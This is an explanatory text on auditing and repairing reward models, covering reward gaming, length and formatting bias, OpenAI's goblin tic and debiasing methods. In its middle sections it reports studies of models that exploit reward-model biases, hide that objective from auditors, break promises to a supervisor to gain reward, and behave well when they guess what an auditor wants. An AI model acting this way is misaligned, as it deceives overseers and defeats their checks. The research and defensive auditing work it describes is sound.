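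### An accurate reward that trained a failing model

High accuracy on test data is a poor guide to these effects, because training changes which outputs the reward model scores. In an early demonstration, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trained a small network to complete partly filled Sudoku grids, using a reward model that estimated whether the finished grid was valid.

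In the reward model's training data, 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated number among the last nine filled in, and no valid grid did. Checking for repeats was therefore almost enough to judge validity, and the reward model was 99.9% accurate on its test set. The network soon learned to avoid repeats. During the first 1,500 training steps, 92.8% of its outputs without a repeat were invalid, yet these invalid grids received an average reward of 0.983 out of 1. The test set contained very few such grids.

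In a second experiment, Pang and colleagues mislabelled 500 invalid grids as valid among a million examples and made those 500 the only grids ending in 7. The reward model was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tried. After training, about 85% of the network's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A network that had only imitated the positive examples, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right.

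These were small networks, but the problem also occurs in larger ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that scores keep rising after quality has stopped improving, across training methods and model sizes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model apologised persistently, and the training run collapsed.

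### When success and failure rise together

A harmful correlate can also become more common while the model gets better at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores video frames. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. When they instead used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

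Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. It separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.85, because most failures accomplished little and scored low. The AUC was only 0.54 between successes and wrong-drawer failures. Both outcomes scored far above the average attempt, so training increased both.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a check to run before training. The developer runs the untrained robot, labels and scores each attempt, and compares the bad outcome's average score with that of the outcomes it would replace. For the drawers, the comparison is with all the other attempts. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but chose between two cubes by position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one. The check flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised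 wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

The check was correct in all nine studies, including seven where the prediction was made before training. It needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It works only if someone has thought of the bad outcome and can label it.

### Length in preference training

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain from preference training came from length. They trained chatbots on three datasets: WebGPT (answers to general questions), Stack (technical answers) and RLCD (conversations). They then grouped replies of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group.

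| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Total reward gain | Share of gain at similar length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from writing longer replies. The win rates are how often AI judges preferred the trained chatbot to the original one. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, and the chatbots did about as well.

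The band analysis can't separate length from features that accompany it, such as extra detail, and RATE's results suggest that length alone has a smaller effect. The AI judges may also favour long replies, but that does not fully explain the win rates. On WebGPT, the longest of eight replies from the original chatbot averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The chatbot trained on length alone averaged only 118 tokens but won 56% of the time, so its training had changed something besides length. A developer who saw only the win rate would have had no reason to suspect that the reward ignored content.

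### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's released models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures, a habit that *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces to one such bonus. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

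With GPT-5.4, the increase was larger, and a second investigation found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", used a prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as common there as elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

The prompt explained some of this, but the habit had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

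The developers had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. According to OpenAI, later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers use supervised fine-tuning to train a model to imitate earlier model outputs. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" also appeared as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

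OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and mentions of creatures rose again in that model even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them when the model is used in Codex.

The comparison that identified the reward needs only some outputs and the reward, so it could have been run before training, but an auditor would have had to think of checking for goblins. A written statement of what the Nerdy reward should predict would have included playful metaphors. A search for correlates missing from that statement might then have shown that replies containing certain words scored higher than equally playful replies without them. Sampling ordinary outputs might not have been enough, because a word that appears once in 10,000 replies will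 probably be absent from a sample of 5,000. An auditor could instead insert candidate words into existing replies and rescore them.

Such a test would also have measured the bonus. OpenAI reports how often the reward favoured creature words but not by how much, so nobody outside the company can use the formula to estimate the expected increase. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and a controlled rewrite would have shown whether they were. No test of the reward alone could have predicted the spread to other personalities, because that depends on how the language model generalises. To catch that spread, developers have to track how often the word appears during training in responses to prompts where the reward doesn't apply.

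### Exploiting biases that training never rewarded

The formula treats each prompt separately and predicts no change in an attribute that doesn't affect the reward. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns in one setting can carry over to another. In an extreme case, the network might learn a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to have this tendency. They invented 52 biases of reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. They trained the model on artificial documents, including news articles and paper abstracts, that described these biases as real. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the biases and left out examples where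 the other five could apply.

The model also began to exploit the five held-out biases. It exploited new biases described in an article in the prompt as well, and did so more often than it followed the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. Versions not trained on the artificial documents did this much less. A model given descriptions of a reward model's flaws may therefore exploit them even if its own training never rewarded doing so.

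The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams that knew nothing about the training to find out what was wrong with the model.

| Team | Access | Result | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 11 hours |
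| 3 | Weights, training data | Found the objective | 6 hours |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | More than 14 hours without success |

The successful teams all found the artificial documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining data they received. A researcher on the first team found an autoencoder feature for reward-model bias after giving the model a sentence about "potentially concerning behaviors". The third team, which wasn't allowed to use autoencoders, started the model's reply with the opening of a fake private note and let the model continue. Many of the continuations mentioned reward models. The fourth team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

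The result supports giving auditors the training data, but the task may have been unusually easy for those who had it, because the documents stated the biases outright. Training data may not describe real biases this way. A later analysis found that a simple search by meaning could have replaced the autoencoders the first team used. The four teams also differed in size and background, so their times can't be used to rank the methods.

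Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on pairs of high-reward and low-reward replies, without reinforcement learning. It also exploited held-out biases, while a version trained only to imitate high-reward replies generalised less well.

After training to resist questioning, the replicated model almost never revealed its objective in conversation. Two indirect methods that had sometimes worked on the original model, such as having the model write the user's side of a conversation, also failed. An autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model was more promising. One of its features was active when the replicated model exploited several unrelated biases, such as recommending films or adding needless decimal places. It also responded to chemistry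 and technology. The researchers did not test whether an auditor unaware of the objective would have noticed the feature.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Marks and colleagues created this tendency on purpose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ordinary reinforcement learning also produces it. The study used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or an automatic test.

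A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave alike when both want the same thing. The researchers therefore made two copies of each saved version and trained them on artificial documents with opposite claims. In one set of documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code and the user prefers the alternative. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their summary of the work, defines the grader gap as

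gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the style when the user prefers it).

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer they expect the evaluator to want.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap grew during o3's training, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. Similar comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as users against developers, changed much less. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

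The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish without it. The documents describe either a grader that rewards finishing and developers who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and developers who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
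|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured models whose tendencies they already knew. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had also learned to cheat, but less thoroughly. The o3 results come from versions that OpenAI had not yet given safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves.

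An auditor's list of measured bonuses predicts a model's behaviour less reliably if the model seeks reward. Such a model may adopt an attribute because it expects a reward, even if the score gives none for it. It may also behave well in an audit because it has guessed what the auditor wants.

### Ranking the findings

The auditor still has to decide which findings to address first. This table shows four invented findings about a reward model whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. The bonus is the average change in score from adding the attribute, and the prediction uses the formula with β = 10.

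| Attribute | Correlation with score | Bonus | Frequency before | Predicted frequency | Harm if it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 0.05 | 0.1 | 40% | 64% | Slight |
| Creature metaphors | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.1% | 2% | Slight |
| Agreement with a user's false belief | 0.07 | 0.2 | 15% | 57% | Serious |
| Invented sources | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.5% | 22% | Serious |

Agreement with false beliefs matters most because it would become much more common and could do real damage, even though its bonus is only half that of invented sources. Invented sources come second. The lists would spread further than invented sources but matter less.

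An attribute matters to the extent that adding it to outputs that lack it changes the score. When outcomes exclude each other, such as opening one drawer or another, each should be compared with whatever it would replace.

A correlate matters more when the model can easily produce it. A model can add "Thank you" to almost any reply, and a preference inherited from the reward model's base, such as one for words about love or freedom, applies to almost any topic. A sound proof is much harder to produce, so a bonus for sound proofs is harder to exploit. An attribute's frequency in the base model is a rough guide to how easily the model can produce it, but that frequency can be too low for a sample to reveal. If an attribute never appears in 5,000 replies, its true frequency could still be about 0.06%. With a bonus of 0.4 and β = 25, an attribute that starts at that frequency would appear in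 more than 90% of replies after training.

The auditor should consider how much harm the attribute would do if it appeared in most outputs. Mentioning a goblin is charming once, but not thousands of times. Agreement with a false belief could do harm even if it stayed rare, for example in a conversation about medicine. The auditor should also consider whether anyone would notice the attribute spreading. Users and employees reported the goblins because the word is conspicuous, but they might mistake a gradual rise in agreement for politeness.

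**Accuracy at the top end.** Training and selection both favour the highest-scoring outputs, so mistakes there cost more than mistakes elsewhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive the effect for scorers that put some replies in the wrong order. If true quality and scores both run evenly from 0 to 1, their formula gives these averages for the true quality of the tuned model's replies:

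| Scorer | β = 20 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks all replies correctly | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Reverses the order of the best 10% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Reverses the order of the other 90% | 0.84 | 0.97 |

At the higher pressure, a scorer that is wrong about most replies but right about the best ones does better than one that is right about most replies but wrong about the best. The calculation assumes the score depends only on true quality. With a real scorer, the auditor should also check whether a side attribute is more common among the top-scoring outputs than among the rest.

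Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, directly audited the highest scores from a robot's reward model. A video model generated footage of what would happen if the robot carried out each of five possible action sequences, and the reward model predicted the quality of each result. One of the five sequences was a training example. The researchers had also run every sequence in a simulator, so they could compare the predictions with what happened.

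In 310 of 384 test situations, the reward model scored one of the four alternatives highest. In 219 of those 310 cases, the alternative was worse than the existing example. Average quality still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, because some of the other replacements were much better. The average alone would not show that most replacements were worse.

Kong and colleagues then looked for high-score mismatches, large errors in which the predicted quality is at least 0.58, the actual quality is at most 0.42, and the gap between them is at least 0.20. They found 23 among the 310 cases. They trained a second model, the auditor, to predict mismatches from the reward model's outputs, its uncertainty and basic checks on the imagined video. The auditor separated mismatches from the other cases with an AUC of 0.77. Mismatches made up 22.6% of the fifth of cases it rated riskiest and 1.6% of the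 fifth it rated safest.

The errors also affected training. Robots trained on the existing examples succeeded 73.25% of the time. Replacing examples only when the predicted improvement was large enough raised the success rate to 74.78%. Also rejecting the replacements that the auditor flagged as risky raised it to 76.25%.

For a chatbot's reward model, an auditor could sample 64 replies to each prompt and ask trusted reviewers to compare the three highest-scoring replies with three from the middle, without showing them the scores. If the reviewers don't prefer the top replies, optimising the score further is unlikely to improve quality. The auditor should repeat the comparison during training, because the model will start to produce replies that score higher than any in the original sample.

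## Removing a dependence and auditing again

OpenAI addressed its goblin problem partly by removing the reward that favoured goblins. An overseer who still needs the score must remove one dependence and keep everything else the scorer has learned, which is harder. The overseer can change the training data or method, or edit the finished scorer.

### Changing the data

The simplest repair is to balance the data. Suppose replies are either long or short, and the long reply won 700 of 1,000 comparisons. Giving each of those 700 pairs a weight of 3/7 makes long and short replies win equally often in the weighted data, so length alone no longer helps predict the winner.

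Balancing can create a length penalty where there was no length bias. If the raters ignored length, and long replies won only because they were better, the new weights still multiply the odds of a long reply winning by 3/7 at every level of quality. Since ln(3/7) ≈ −0.85, a Bradley–Terry scorer that fits the weighted data will score a long reply 0.85 points below an equally good short one.

Counterfactual pairs avoid this by changing length while holding quality fixed. For example, a developer can write a longer and a shorter version of each reply in a pair, then keep the original label for all four combinations of the two replies. This works only if the rewrites change only length, which is hard to do.

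*BiasReducer* compares two ways to repair the training data of five already trained reward models. One adds pairs built from existing preference data, following an earlier method, RRM. The other adds pairs in which a rewrite has changed a named attribute, such as length or confidence. In both cases, the models then continue training on a mixture of old and new pairs.

The comparison uses three benchmarks. RM-Bench-Hard sets a correct reply against an incorrect one with richer styling. Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 comparisons in which people preferred the shorter reply, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. JudgeBiasBench covers seven superficial cues, including an authoritative tone. These are the average accuracies:

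| Repair | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Pairs built from existing data | 56.7% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| Pairs with a rewritten attribute | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |

The gains are modest, and not every model improved. On Arena-StyleConflict, a reward model built on InternLM2 fell from 50.7% to 48.9% with the first repair and 48.2% with the second.

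### Changing the training method

Rewriting works only for attributes that someone has named. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose a training method called CausalRM that needs no such list. It splits the reward model's final activations into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512, and computes the score from the causal part alone. Training minimises

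L = L(preferences) + λ₁K(causal) + λ₂K(non-causal) + λ₃L(reconstruction) − λ₄L(adversary).

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Each K penalises one part for storing information about the original activations, while the reconstruction term penalises the two parts together for losing it. The adversary is a second scorer that learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part. Its term has a minus sign, so the rest of the network learns to make the adversary fail.

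Nothing in this loss marks length as non-causal, despite the names. If longer replies usually win in the training data, length helps predict preferences, so the adversary's term pushes length out of the non-causal part. The support for the method therefore has to come from its experiments.

To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred maths solutions by length and compared the groups' average scores. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods designed specifically to remove length bias. Without the adversary, CausalRM's standard deviation rose to 0.13.

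They also planted a bias by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred replies and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. A standard reward model's accuracy fell to 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than with clean training data, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points, to 70.6%. The paper calls this opening sycophantic, but a fixed phrase is probably much easier to isolate than agreement with a user's false belief.

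It isn't clear that the method works for the reason its design suggests. The penalty on the causal part should make it less likely to store a useless phrase, yet removing that penalty lowered performance in the planted-bias test by only 0.5 points, while removing the penalty on the non-causal part lowered it by 6.7.

The drawbacks were small. Average accuracy on the maths problems rose from 67.9% to 70.1%, although accuracy on MATH, the harder of the two datasets, fell from 60.2% to 58.4%. Training took 6.5 hours instead of 6.2.

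### Suppressing features in a finished model

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, remove a preference for formatting without any retraining of the reward model:

1. Collect 500 replies formatted in Markdown, with headings, lists and bold text. Make a plain copy of each with the same words.
2. Run both versions through the reward model. Convert the activations in its first ten layers into features, using sparse autoencoders trained on the base model.
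3. For each feature, measure how much stronger it is in the formatted version on average, and how much this difference varies between replies. Keep the ten features that combine a large average with little variation.
4. Whenever the model scores a reply, set these ten features to zero and rebuild the activations from the remaining ones.

The test, RM-Bench, compares correct and incorrect replies in different styles. The correct reply has the richer style in Easy comparisons and the plainer one in Hard comparisons, while in Normal comparisons the styles match. A scorer that ignored style would do equally well on Easy and Hard, so the gap between them is a measure of the bias. These are the results for a reward model from Skywork:

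| Version | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 41.6 points |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% | 27.4 points |
| Average formatting difference subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% | −60.7 points |

Setting the features to zero removed about a third of the gap and lowered accuracy on Normal comparisons by 0.8 points. Accuracy on Easy comparisons also fell, but this is a different kind of loss, because formatting had been helping the original model get some of them right. Across six reward models, accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by an average of 7.3 points, but about 70% of the gap remained. Some of the remaining gap may come from length, since RM-Bench's richer styles are also longer.

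The last row shows a cruder repair, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations from every reply's activations. The repaired score favors plain replies more strongly than the original favored formatted ones, and it does little better than guessing when the styles match. An overseer who looked only at Hard comparisons would still think this version the best by far.

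### Editing the reward head

*BiasReducer* changes only the weights w that turn the final activations into a score. Its autoencoder has a coordinate for each of seven attributes. For each one, it calculates C, the covariance between the activations and that coordinate, and then sets

w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C,

where λ controls the size of the edit. With λ = 1, the edit has the same effect on the score as erasing the direction C from the activations. In the earlier example of a reward head with weights (2, 1) and length along (1, 2), the new weights are (2, 1) − 0.8 × (1, 2) = (1.2, −0.6), and the score no longer depends on length.

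For each attribute, the method picks the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores. It then combines up to four edits. Neither step uses preference labels from the new dataset. On the three benchmarks used to compare the data repairs, the edits raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, more than either data repair.

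An edit with λ = 1 makes the score uncorrelated with the attribute. If the attribute is length and better replies really are longer, this is the wrong goal, because the edit, like LEACE, turns a score that depends only on quality into one with a hidden length penalty.

Such a penalty could raise scores on two of the benchmarks. In Arena-StyleConflict, people always preferred the shorter reply, so a scorer that always chose the shorter one would be 100% accurate. RM-Bench-Hard likewise contains only comparisons in which the plainer reply is correct. The method also allows λ to exceed 1, which reverses the correlation. An auditor would need matching comparisons in which the longer or more heavily formatted reply is better.

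*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of edit more direct by building the reward head on sparse features from the start. An overseer can then lower the weight of one named feature without changing the score of any reply where that feature is inactive.

### Correcting unstable preferences

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies changes that reverse a reward model's preference without changing the substance of the replies, such as paraphrases or an added sentence that praises the worse reply. It tests two repairs. One suppresses the 200 sparse features that become most active in altered replies. The other leaves the reward model as it is and adds a learned correction to its score:

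r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + v·z(x, y) + b,

where z holds the reply's normalised sparse features, and training sets v and b. The training restores the right order for altered pairs and keeps the correction close to zero for unaltered ones.

The tests used pairs that the reward model had judged correctly until the alteration, so it started at 100% on the unaltered pairs and 0% on the altered ones. These are the results for added sentences on a Llama-based model:

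| Repair | Altered pairs | Unaltered pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Suppressing features | 25.2% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Learned correction | 81.3% | 96.1% | 86.4% |

Suppression harmed a Qwen-based model much more, reducing its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 57.9%. The learned correction worked less well on paraphrases, restoring only 20.5% of the Llama-based model's preferences. Paraphrases change many words slightly, so the correction has no single phrase to respond to.

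### How a repair can mislead

Retraining can shift weight from the removed cue to a correlated one. Suppose raters' choices follow q + 0.5l, where q is quality and l is length, and formatting f has a correlation of 0.8 with length. All three variables have a standard deviation of 1, and neither length nor formatting is related to quality. If a developer hides length from the scorer, the best linear substitute is q + 0.4f. Its covariance with length is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, compared with 0.5 before, so 64% of the covariance remains. A chatbot trained on the new score would also learn to add headings. Similarly, the networks that predicted diet from knee X-rays learned a new shortcut when researchers blocked an old one.

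The model can also retain information that the audit doesn't detect. Editing the reward head leaves the activations unchanged, so length remains as easy to read from them as before, and later training could make the score depend on it again. A repair that changes the activations may hide the information from only one kind of probe, as linear erasure does. In one test from *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a linear probe on ordinary activations had 49.2% accuracy in distinguishing paraphrased pairs from originals, no better than guessing. A small network given sparse features computed from the same activations had 92.7% accuracy.

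Removing a bias may also remove a legitimate signal. Sun and colleagues took the ten formatting features they had found in the Skywork model and suppressed them in another reward model, Tulu. Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but on Normal comparisons, where a preference for formatting can't help, it fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. They suggest that Tulu also uses these features to judge clarity and structure.

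### The second audit

The overseer first repeats the original tests on the repaired scorer, with the same data and thresholds. These tests should include cases where the removed cue points to the right answer and cases where it points to the wrong one, because the second kind alone would not reveal an overcorrected scorer. If the written statement says that longer answers should win when the extra length adds something useful, the overseer also needs pairs of answers that test this.

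The overseer then adds attributes to the audit that correlate with the one removed. After a repair for length, these might include headings, number of examples, repetition and formal vocabulary. The overseer measures how much each one moves the score before and after the repair. If one moves the score more after the repair, this suggests that weight has shifted to it, even if the score no longer responds to length.

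The second audit should include some data and probes that played no part in the repair. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a learned correction restored 81.3% of preferences in the original test, but 68.7% when the added sentences came from templates it had not seen in training. A detector for paraphrases fell from 94.6% accuracy to 72.5% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases. Both had learned something general, but less than the original tests suggested.

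If a developer tests ten repairs on the same new data and keeps whichever one passes, the audit has become part of the selection, and that repair may have passed by luck. The overseer should keep a final set of tests that nobody uses until the developer has chosen a repair.

Repeating a repair with random features, as a placebo, helps to show whether the selected features matter. In a further experiment with a different reward model, suppressing the 200 selected features restored 35.4% of the preferences that paraphrasing had reversed, and suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8%, so the selection made almost no difference. The selection clearly mattered for preferences reversed by a trigger word that an attacker had planted in training, where suppressing the selected features restored 95.1% and suppressing random features restored 14.1%.

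The overseer also has to check that the score still follows its target. Yang and colleagues tested this by changing only the final answer in correct maths solutions to a wrong one. The score fell in 86.1% of cases for CausalRM, 65.0% for a standard reward model, and 29.1% for InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the activations without splitting them.

InfoRM's problem barely showed in its ordinary accuracy. On pairs of maths solutions, InfoRM was 66.1% accurate, close to the standard model's 67.9%. But when Yang and colleagues used it to train a language model, the share of problems the language model solved fell from 66.9% to 48.0%. The language model had often stopped giving a final answer in the required format. Changing the answers in a few hundred solutions would have exposed the weakness before training.

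If developers will train another model on the repaired score, the second audit should include a short training run, with a separate judge to assess the results. *BiasReducer* reports such a run with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Its replies averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training on the original reward model, and 285 after training on the edited one. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward and 4.53 with the edited one, and found less sycophancy with the latter. With a second language model, replies were again shorter under the edited reward, and quality was almost the same (4.02 and 4.01).
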